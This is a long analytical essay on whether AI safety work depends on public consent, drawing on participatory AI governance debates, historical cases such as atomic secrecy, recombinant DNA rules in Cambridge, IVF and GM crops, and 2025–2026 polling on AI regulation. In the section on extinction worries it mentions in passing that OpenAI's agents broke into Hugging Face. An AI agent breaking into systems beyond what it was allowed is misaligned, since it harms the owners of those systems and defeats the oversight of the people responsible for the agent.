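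There are good reasons not to make such votes binding. Many of OpenAI's participants wanted tailored political content, and each request may look harmless on its own. The danger comes from millions of such messages, and nobody can see that danger by ranking four answers to one prompt. A company is also answerable for its product in a way that an anonymous panel isn't.

A company could still promise in advance to adopt each proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. This would add to what Schmidt calls throughput legitimacy and let outsiders see whether the company only accepts suggestions that require no sacrifice. OpenAI came fairly close in 2025, when it explained its main refusals, but it didn't check with participants that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

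That matters because a company can use a survey to present its rules as democratic while it makes the bigger decisions alone. Huang and colleagues themselves worry that work like theirs could distract from public input into a developer's organisation and governance, which their method doesn't cover.

The survey topics give this criticism some support. Participants considered how a chatbot should talk about politics, sex or hiring, but not whether the company should train a more powerful model or how much risk of a catastrophe it may run. For a technical safety project, those last two are the most important choices about what counts as safe. OpenAI handles the most severe dangers in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, and its 2025 study covered only the Model Spec. The public can't check whether a test for deception works, but it could have a view on how reliable the test should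 be before a company releases the model.

### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that more participation is the wrong goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he opposes the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He gives five reasons:

- The case for participation is weak, because AI development doesn't by itself call for the kind of democratic justification that a government needs.
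- Participation duplicates institutions that already exist, such as legislatures and regulators.
- It takes a lot of time and money, which can itself lead to injustice.
- The people who take part can overlook important moral problems.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

The first reason is the most fundamental and the hardest to assess. Lazar thinks that people subject to power exercised through AI must be able to tell whether that power is legitimate. If a chatbot is an ordinary product, however, its maker needs no more of a mandate than a car company does. Lazar's view becomes more plausible as a few companies' models come to shape what very many people read and how employers treat them. It applies even more clearly to catastrophic risks, which fall on people who never bought the product.

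The claim about duplication depends on how well the existing institutions work. Legislatures can set limits on AI, and some governments already consult the public about it. But lawmakers can't vote on every default in a chatbot, so someone else will have to decide the details. Public participation may be worth the effort where the company would otherwise decide them alone.

The worry about time and expense is easier to accept. People with two jobs are less likely to spend evenings on a panel about AI, so a process that depends on volunteers will tend to favour those with time to spare. Paying participants and choosing them by lot would help, but it would make the process even more expensive.

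Himmelreich would rather make the bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. In AI safety, this could mean a government testing institute that publishes the level of risk it will accept, takes evidence from the people affected and answers to elected representatives. Its staff would still design the tests, but a legislature could overrule them on how much risk to accept, whereas a company that runs its own survey can ignore the result.

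## What happened when other technologies had, or lacked, public consent

Legislatures have long set limits on risky research and left the technical work to specialists. Britain has governed human embryo research roughly this way since 1990. By contrast, European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops for more than five years, and a city council in California ended an experiment that its own consultants considered safe. These cases are a rough test of whether technical projects that lack public consent get stopped or diverted.

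### The atomic scientists and the 1946 Act

Atomic secrecy began with physicists. From early 1939, Leo Szilard and others, many of them refugees from Europe, urged colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission that might help Nazi Germany. A US government committee had no interest in controlling this information, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, so the physicists held back papers themselves. One of those papers reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and spent the war trying to use heavy water, which they never had enough of.

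Nobody consulted the public about this, and it may have slowed the German bomb programme. It was a success for experts acting quietly, but it depended on the field being small and most of its members fearing the same enemy.

After the war the scientists needed allies. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which lawyers working for the War Department had drafted. It would have put all atomic energy under a powerful commission, let military officers hold the commission's top two staff jobs, and allowed prison sentences for scientists who shared information. Representative Andrew May allowed only one day of hearings, mostly with witnesses close to the military. Szilard and other critics called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

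The scientists had almost no lobbying experience, and they were divided. Many at Los Alamos were loyal to Robert Oppenheimer, who supported the bill. But *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) reports that by the end of October the four main bomb-project sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists argued for civilian control, open science and international control of the bomb. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation backed them. President Truman dropped his support for the bill before the end of November.

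Senator Brien McMahon's replacement bill put five civilians in charge. His first draft also left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress struggled to separate the two, and in February 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada. The final Act kept the civilian commission but created "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about atomic weapons and energy. Such information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone who had never worked for the government. The penalties for publishing it included death (Wellerstein 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*).

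Quist describes the Act's controls on information as stricter than any Congress has imposed before or since. That is hard to reconcile with the National WWII Museum's claim that the scientists loosened the restrictions on sharing knowledge. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied on the bill, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

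Official secrecy extended to scientists who had not worked on the atomic bomb. In 1946, nine of them at the University of Pennsylvania wrote a book from published sources to show that any competent physicist could work out the bomb's supposed secrets. One chapter described the implosion method used in the Nagasaki bomb. The new director of Los Alamos advised the War Department to make no comment, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, insisted that the section come out, and the scientists agreed to remove it. Decades later, the government took a journalist, Howard Morland, to court for working out how the hydrogen bomb functioned, but it eventually dropped the case, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*.

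The scientists won on the question the public could follow most easily, whether generals or civilians should be in charge. On secrecy, they asked Congress to accept a subtle distinction between basic science and its applications, and a spy scandal was enough to defeat them. Broad support probably gave them much less control over the details of the law than over its main principle.

### A regulator that also promoted nuclear power

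The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for developing atomic energy, and from 1954 it also regulated the private companies that wanted to build reactors. By the 1960s critics said its radiation rules were too weak. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the critics were right, because much of the information was secret and the agency setting the rules also wanted the plants built. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. A government testing institute that also had to promote its country's AI industry would invite the same suspicion, even if its tests were excellent.

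Public opposition helped end nuclear power in Germany. A commentary in IPS Journal says that opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan led the government to shut down every plant. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because Germans had been protesting against reactors since the 1970s and an earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase them out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months, after Fukushima. The last three reactors closed in 2023. France kept its reactors after the same disaster. An accident seems to do a technology the most damage where organised opponents already have a plan that a government can adopt.

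### Recombinant DNA and the citizens of Cambridge

Molecular biologists in the 1970s warned the public about their own work before it had hurt anyone, which makes them one of the closest parallels to AI safety researchers. They had learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the technique could make harmless bacteria resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. In July 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments.

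*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the halt. In February 1975 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California, along with some lawyers, journalists and officials. They had very little data on the risks. They concluded that the research should continue under strict safety rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines, which set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1 to P4, and required weakened organisms for some of the work.

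Berg and Singer, who helped run the meeting, judge it a success because Congress passed no restrictive law, the guidelines loosened as evidence came in, and after twenty years and millions of experiments nobody had documented any harm to public health. They also say that the meeting deliberately left out the ethics of genetic engineering, partly for lack of time. Another motive was self-protection. As *Trust in Science* points out, Berg wrote elsewhere that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

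The public debate happened anyway. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and announced a public meeting about it in a local paper's classified advertisements. The notice mentioned cells, tumours and viruses, but not recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came. Then a weekly newspaper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), one of the mayor's secretaries noticed the story.

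The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also spoke for people in East Cambridge who had lived beside factories for generations and rarely had a say in where the factories were built. He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The NIH saw the issue as how to run a laboratory safely, but Vellucci and the scientists who sided with him made it a matter of public health, over which the city had legal power.

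In July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments at levels P3 and P4, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. It also set up a board of residents. In August the City of Cambridge's manager told the council that he had rejected a panel made up of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The people he chose included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. (They weren't all neutral. One, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, had ties to Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had raised the alarm.)

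The board unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter rules than the NIH required. The council made the proposals law in February 1977, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The city banned P4 work and set up its own committee to oversee the universities.

This made research harder for scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that the city forbade work that the national guidelines allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready. By 1977 Berg, who had led the original call for a halt, was telling a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations.

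Companies came to value the rules. In 1980 Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, was looking for an American site. Its finance chief noted that Cambridge had stricter regulations than other places, but that the battle there "has been fought", whereas neighbouring cities were uncertain. When Biogen's inquiry revealed that the council had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, the company worked with the city to write new ones. It accepted inspections and fees, but successfully opposed a yearly review of its permit because it was about to spend millions on a building.

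A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville next door, which had no rules for such work. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981. The company's founder said he was willing to swallow anything the laboratory made. An alderman asked how Somerville was supposed to feel about work that had frightened scientists themselves five years before. The company gave up on the site, met more protests in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. By then even Vellucci wanted the taxes and jobs. He privately warned the firm's head that he would "roast" him at the public hearing, but told him not to worry about it.

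Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance helped anchor the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Scheffler agrees, and counts ninety communities around Boston that had passed similar rules by 2024. Their argument is persuasive about why Biogen preferred Cambridge to Somerville, but it doesn't show that biotechnology needed public consent. Biogen mainly wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and Genentech did very well in South San Francisco, which it chose partly to avoid regulation.

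Somerville's reaction also points to a drawback of warning the public. The scientists' own alarm was the residents' best argument, and later reassurance didn't cancel it out. AI developers who say their products could cause a catastrophe should expect people to quote those warnings back at them whenever they want to build something.

### IVF, embryos and a 14-day limit

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is the best evidence that the public can come to accept a technology after it is already in use. In 1971, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe asked Britain's Medical Research Council for long-term support, and it refused. Many people were suspicious of their work. They continued without the council's money, and in 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through IVF. The suspicion began to fade in the early 1980s, after more IVF babies were born, according to *The politics of human embryo research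 and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011).

Parliament hadn't voted on IVF before Edwards and Steptoe developed it, and public approval might have taken a very long time. But anybody could recognise the benefit of a healthy child, and a failed attempt mostly affected people who had chosen to take part. An AI safety team that makes a dangerous mistake can't count on the public recognising the benefit of its work, or on the harm falling mostly on people who chose to take part.

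The success of IVF raised the harder question of what else scientists could do with embryos in a laboratory. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of sixteen under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Two years later the committee recommended allowing research under licence, but only until the 14th day after fertilisation. At about day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins.

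Many MPs were appalled, and in 1985 Enoch Powell came close to getting a complete ban on embryo research through Parliament. Scientists then organised a campaign, as the atomic physicists had done. They found a weak point in the opposition. Powell hated embryo research but approved of one thing it might lead to, preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test an embryo for inherited disease before placing it in the womb. Campaigners argued that PGD would be impossible without research, and Powell demanded to see the projects.

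Researchers showed in rabbits in 1968 that something like preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD) could work, but Theodosiou and Johnson find no serious effort to use it in people until 1986. They conclude that the threat of a ban on embryo research gave scientists a reason to try. Five days before the Commons voted in 1990, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies using PGD. MPs, who mostly voted without party instructions, chose to license embryo research instead of banning it.

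The timing fits Theodosiou and Johnson's argument, but a technical advance could also explain it. A new method for copying tiny amounts of DNA reached embryologists in late 1986, and the Hammersmith team used it. Theodosiou and Johnson reply that animal researchers had managed without it. The politics and the new method probably both mattered. If they are right about the politics, a hostile Parliament delayed the science and also pushed scientists towards a use that the public could see the point of.

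In an interview excerpted by BioEdge, Warnock later said that the proposals got through Parliament only because of the fixed cut-off. But the cut-off alone can't have been enough. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* describes how a US advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979. The board's report didn't lead to a law, whereas Warnock's did, according to Baker Institute (2022). The US federal government then funded almost no embryo research, while private clinics faced few national rules. Britain ended up with more public control and more publicly supported science than the US.

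The limit was also easy to accept because in 1990 nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for anything like 14 days. Scientists have since come close, and in June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported growing calls to revisit the rule. It also warned that the law was falling behind research on embryo models made from stem cells. So there is a precedent for Leicht's worry about a training threshold that no longer tracks the danger. Even so, the British limit has lasted more than three decades, which would be a very long time in AI.

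### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Later that year ships began arriving from the United States with GM soya mixed with the ordinary kind. Shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained GM soya, and the benefits went mostly to farmers and to Monsanto, the company that sold the seed.

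Campaigners and supermarkets responded faster than regulators did. By 1999 British chains were removing genetically modified (GM) ingredients from their own-brand products. That June five governments, led by France and Greece, said they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules.

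Choice alone might not have prevented this. From 1996 two British supermarkets sold tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and at a lower price, and it sold well. They still withdrew it once the wider argument over GM food grew. But its sales at least suggest that many shoppers were willing to buy a GM product when they knew what it was and benefited from it.

The EU got its new rules, but they didn't restore confidence. The backlash stopped most of the growing of GM crops in Europe and much of the research. European farmers still grow only one GM crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. The backlash didn't stop Europe from using GM crops, and its farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya.

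Most of the maize and soya that American farmers plant is genetically modified, yet the American public isn't keen on GM crops either. According to IPS Journal, 37% of Americans thought GM food was safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020, compared with about 88% of scientists in one survey. This distrust had little effect on American agriculture because no government there was willing to act on it. In Europe, a handful of ministers could block an approval, and campaigners knew which ones to pressure.

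### Three small geoengineering tests

The researchers in all three tests were trying to reduce a risk, so their work was closer to AI safety than the crop companies' work was. Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the planet. The researchers wanted to find out whether it could work and what might go wrong, and nobody involved was planning to do it at scale.

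SPICE, a British project, planned to test its equipment by pumping roughly 150 litres of water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. In September 2011 its public funders postponed the test so that the team could do more to consult people, and dozens of environmental and other groups called for it to be cancelled. The team cancelled the test in 2012. Its leader, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that two people connected with the project had filed on the equipment. The water was harmless, but the patent application gave critics a reason to ask whether someone stood to profit from a planetary emergency.

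Harvard's SCoPEx team eventually hoped to release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 it planned a flight from northern Sweden that would release nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting that nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard closed the project in 2024.

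A month later a team from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The organisers had kept their plans quiet, partly because they feared critics would try to stop them. City officials said they learned of the experiment from the press. They halted it in May and hired consultants, who found no measurable risk to health. In June the city council voted unanimously against letting it resume.

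In each case there was almost no physical danger, so evidence of safety didn't help much. The objectors wanted to know who had decided and where the research was leading. In Alameda, secrecy made things worse because people objected to that too.

It isn't clear that consultation would have saved the tests. The Saami Council opposed the technology itself as well as the process, and many environmentalists think research on a remedy gives governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Consultation might only have given these opponents more time to organise. By contrast, Australian researchers have sprayed sea salt near the Great Barrier Reef since 2020 with much less trouble. They had government funding and were trying to protect the reef, which local people cared about.

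AI safety researchers face a similar complaint. Training a model to behave well makes the model easier to sell, just as a cooling technology might make it easier to go on polluting. Ngo himself has made this point about human feedback. People may oppose a project that is harmless in itself because they think it helps something else go ahead.

### When public support blocks useful technology

Richard Ngo has also used environmentalism as a warning about movements that succeed. In his view, it won enormous public sympathy and then did great damage. He says it caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He also blames it for opposition to geoengineering, environmental reviews that now delay clean energy, obstacles to new housing, and resistance to golden rice, a GM crop designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He asked his audience to discount his claims by about 20%, and he credited the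 movement with steering money into solar power.

The claim about climate change needs a discount of more than 20%. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Reactors also wouldn't have replaced the oil in cars. Ngo's list leaves out the cleaner air and water that came from laws the same movement won in the 1970s. Golden rice is a better example, although critics aren't to blame for the whole delay, because the first version contained too little of the nutrient to be much use. But in 2024 a court in the Philippines stopped farmers from growing a later version that regulators had approved, after a case brought by Greenpeace and others.

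His more modest point, that a well-intentioned popular movement can do harm, seems right and fits Leicht's warning that movements find it hard to drop a demand when the facts change. Germany, for example, shut its last reactors while it was still burning coal. A campaign could harm AI safety in a similar way. Ngo's examples include restrictions on openly available models, which outside researchers use to study how AI works internally, and badly drafted rules that prevent companies from adopting safety techniques.

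This is a serious problem for people who want a mass movement, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out. The atomic commission excluded the public and ended up with a reputation it couldn't repair. Ngo attributes environmentalism's trouble to poor judgment about particular technologies. Cambridge's board of residents had a narrower job, and its members spent months on one question, listened to people who disagreed, and supported the research.

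### How far the comparisons reach

History can't settle how much AI safety work depends on public consent, because the cases people remember are the ones where something dramatic happened. Many other technologies spread without anyone asking the public and without much opposition, and few historians write about cases like that. Asilomar gets a lot of attention partly because many scientists regard it as a success, and Katja Grace wrote a long study of it for MIRI. But an essay shared by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that the scientists' habit of governing themselves protected their independence for a while and later bred distrust.

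There is also no proper comparison group, because nobody ran the same project both with and without consent. The best substitutes are places that faced a similar choice at about the same time, such as Cambridge and Somerville, Britain and the United States on embryos, or Europe and the United States on crops. These pairs differ in many other ways, but they deserve more weight than any single story.

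AI differs from each of these technologies. A city inspector could visit a DNA laboratory, but the same AI model can run in many countries at once. The American government owned nearly all atomic technology in 1946, while private companies build most advanced AI. British MPs had six years to argue about embryos after Warnock reported, and the science moved fairly slowly in that time. A safety team inside an AI company doesn't need a field, an airfield or a city council permit to do its research.

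That last difference matters most, because in these cases distrust stopped a project only when someone with the power to refuse acted on it. In Alameda that was the city council, which controlled the site, and in Europe it was ministers, who could block an approval. American farmers kept planting GM crops because nobody with that power refused. A government testing institute is more exposed to public distrust than a company's safety team because it answers directly to ministers. A hostile public could affect the company's team only indirectly, through customers, staff or new laws.

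The comparisons suggest that researchers should tell the people who can stop a project about it before a newspaper does, and disclose any patents or other financial interests at the same time. This won't win over people who object to the whole enterprise, but it would have left them with fewer arguments against SPICE and Alameda.

People are also more likely to accept a technology if they can see what they stand to gain. IVF produced babies, Cambridge gained tax revenue, and the campaign for embryo research could point to a test for inherited disease. Most AI safety work offers nothing so visible. The nearest equivalent may be when a testing body finds a fault in a product people already use and gets the company to fix it.

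A clear limit can win consent from people who otherwise disagree, as the 14-day rule did. For AI, though, legislators would have to put a review date into the law from the start, because a rule about how much risk a model may pose could go out of date before a data centre is finished. Biogen fought yearly reviews because it couldn't plan a building around them, and AI developers would probably make the same objection about their data centres.

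## What the public wants, and whether legislators act on it

Pollsters have often asked people whether they want AI regulated, and most say yes. Pollsters have asked much less about technical safety research, so the evidence that the public supports it is mostly indirect. Some of that evidence may only show that people dislike AI or the companies that make it.

### A choice between safety and innovation

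The most detailed international evidence comes from a survey that Lundgren and Tallberg published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey used a choice experiment, which measures how much changing one feature of a proposal changes the chance that people pick it.

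Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop them (governments or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). Before each set of three pairs, people read a short text on AI's benefits and risks in that area.

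Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being picked by 12.5 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. This slightly understates the preference, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal roughly 61% of the time. Putting governments in charge and making the rules international each added only 2.9 points.

The averages hide large differences between countries. This table gives the effects in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

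| | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg say that people in all seven countries prefer safety, but the evidence for India and China is weak. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, yet these are the two countries that matter most for a treaty.

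The preference for governments looks fragile too. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, which implies people started the survey with almost no preference. The preference for safety didn't depend on the order of the sets in this way.

Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety. For them, the effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller than for people with none of those advantages. Legislators probably spend more time with the advantaged group.

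For technical safety projects, the main limitation is that "safety" had a broad meaning. Someone who wants to stop the police misusing facial recognition would choose the safety proposal, and so would someone worried about a machine supervising warehouse staff. Neither choice shows whether the person supports research on whether advanced models can be controlled. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up for the proposals. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people seem to like almost any regulation of AI when it requires no sacrifice from them.

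### Distrust of AI companies

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey asked a representative sample of Americans in 2023 about measures including slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for regulation. People who trusted the government or thought AI was risky were more likely to support both slowing and bans, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

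In the seven-country study, by contrast, neither kind of trust predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. The countries and dates differ, but the questions asked may explain more of the difference in results. Almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation", so trust may matter less there than in a question about a ban, where people have to decide whom they believe.

A much larger survey by Anthropic (2026) covered 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and only 20% trusted the federal government, while 43% trusted independent experts. Lundgren and Tallberg offered people a choice between governments and firms, and many Americans apparently trust neither, which may be why the preference for governments was so small.

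The 43% is probably the best evidence so far of public support for independent safety work, though it is still a minority. Anthropic also asked people to pick three answers to what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for companies came first with 47%, while 44% chose putting safety over growth, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% chose slowing development. The published results include no question about paying for safety research.

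Evidence of dislike is easier to find. A Cook Political Report poll of 37 swing districts found that voters viewed AI companies unfavourably by two to one, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants, But Love Medicare*. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8% like them.

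A safety team inside an AI company will probably share its employer's unpopularity. An independent laboratory is more likely to avoid this, provided people know that the laboratory is independent and who funds it.

### Whether extinction still comes last

A 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, ranked existential risk last among people's worries about AI. Sander Volten, who founded the organization, said people do care about AI, because they have begun to see what it could do to their children, relationships, jobs and mental health.

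The ranking still held at the end of that year. Anthropic gave people a list of 20 possible harms and asked which ones concerned them personally. Job loss came first at 64%, then losing the ability to think for oneself at 56%. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27% (The Decoder, *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*).

By autumn 2026 the figures looked very different. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz). In another poll, in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, 60% to 65% agreed that AI could eventually pose such a risk, including a majority of Republicans in each state (Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*). Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, helped run that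 poll, but the result is close to Shor's.

These polls don't show that extinction now ranks higher among people's concerns. Shor asked whether it was likely that AI *could* be a threat, and people who agree may still worry far more about their jobs. But Anthropic finished its interviews months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and fear of rogue AI may well have grown since. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, which should help settle this.

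### How much voters care

Shor's respondents ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Pew Research Center got a similar result in October 2026, when 44% of voters called AI very important to their vote. That placed it 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. Supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important (54%) than supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

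People could call any number of issues "very important," so the 44% figure doesn't show how many would change their vote over AI. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll with a similar limitation. Nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI, but they didn't have to weigh this against the candidate's positions on healthcare or immigration. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Eurasia Group analyst Noah Daponte-Smith expected AI to be "background music" in the year's politics, making people more anxious about the economy.

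Still, AI's position is stronger than the rankings suggest. In Pew's list it is within two points of gun policy and abortion, and slightly ahead of the environment. Earlier in 2026 Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, ranked it above all three (Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*). Politicians take guns and abortion very seriously, partly because some voters and donors care about little else. AI safety has few such voters and donors so far, and an average across all voters can't show whether their number is growing.

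The importance voters give to AI can also change quickly. Shor reported that it rose as much in one week of autumn 2026, around the time of Jacob Coxon's widely shared resignation, as in the whole year before. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. In the magazine's polling, voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already use the most AI.

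### What Anthropic's staff expect

People who work on AI may be picturing a different technology than voters are. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the pollster Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults similar questions. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

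Anthropic's staff and the public mostly agree about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group think that current AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expect AI to do this by 2027, against 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of Anthropic's staff.

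Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in believing that AI will improve fast, and people who doubt it are less likely to apply for a job there. But if the staff are even roughly right, the public wants strict rules for a technology it expects to be much weaker than the one it will get. That could mean support for safety work has room to grow. It could also mean that people haven't thought about the measures they would be asked to accept, such as a long delay to a model that could help cure a disease. Curing diseases was the public's most common hope for AI in the Anthropic survey.

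The public is already moving a little. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

### The 99 to 1 vote in the Senate

Public opinion had its clearest success in Congress in July 2025, when it helped to stop a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their own AI laws. In May, the House had narrowly passed a budget bill that included the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it could pass under budget rules, which require only a simple majority.

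Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did the same in late June. Child-safety groups objected because states had been quicker than Congress to protect children online. Musicians wanted to keep state laws against AI copies of their voices, and Steve Bannon was rallying right-wing populists against the ban.

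Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the deciding figure. Her state has a large music industry and had passed one of those laws. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and artists. Campaigners replied that the exceptions were too weak, because a state law could still be blocked if it put too heavy a burden on AI. A day later Blackburn abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the ban. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with everyone including Cruz in favour except Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

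The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Two days earlier it had had a reasonable chance of passing in some form, and once Blackburn changed sides there was little point in defending it. Polls alone can't explain her decision. The pressure came from organised groups with something specific to lose, and the governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers. Few of these groups were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, so safety advocates were junior partners in the coalition that won. The result supports Leicht's view that public pressure is good at blocking bills.

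The victory was also incomplete. GZERO Media reports that Trump has since signed executive orders to curb state AI laws. An order can't repeal a state law by itself. Most Americans wanted government involved in regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans in the Anthropic survey, but a president can ignore that fairly safely if his voters care more about other issues.

### Three governments ask for comments

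Governments also ask the public directly about AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. It examines who replied, how hard each government tried to reach people, and whether officials could show that the replies had changed anything.

Very few people took part in these government consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions in two months in 2023. The United States received 326 in early 2024 on whether developers should make their models openly available, and Colombia received 73 on a national plan for AI. Colombia's consultation lasted just over a week, and more than half of the replies came from academics. In the US, individuals sent 74% of the comments, but the government had asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few.

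Australia put the most effort into its consultation, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and eight round tables, plus three more with ministers. The consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think this may have encouraged people to respond.

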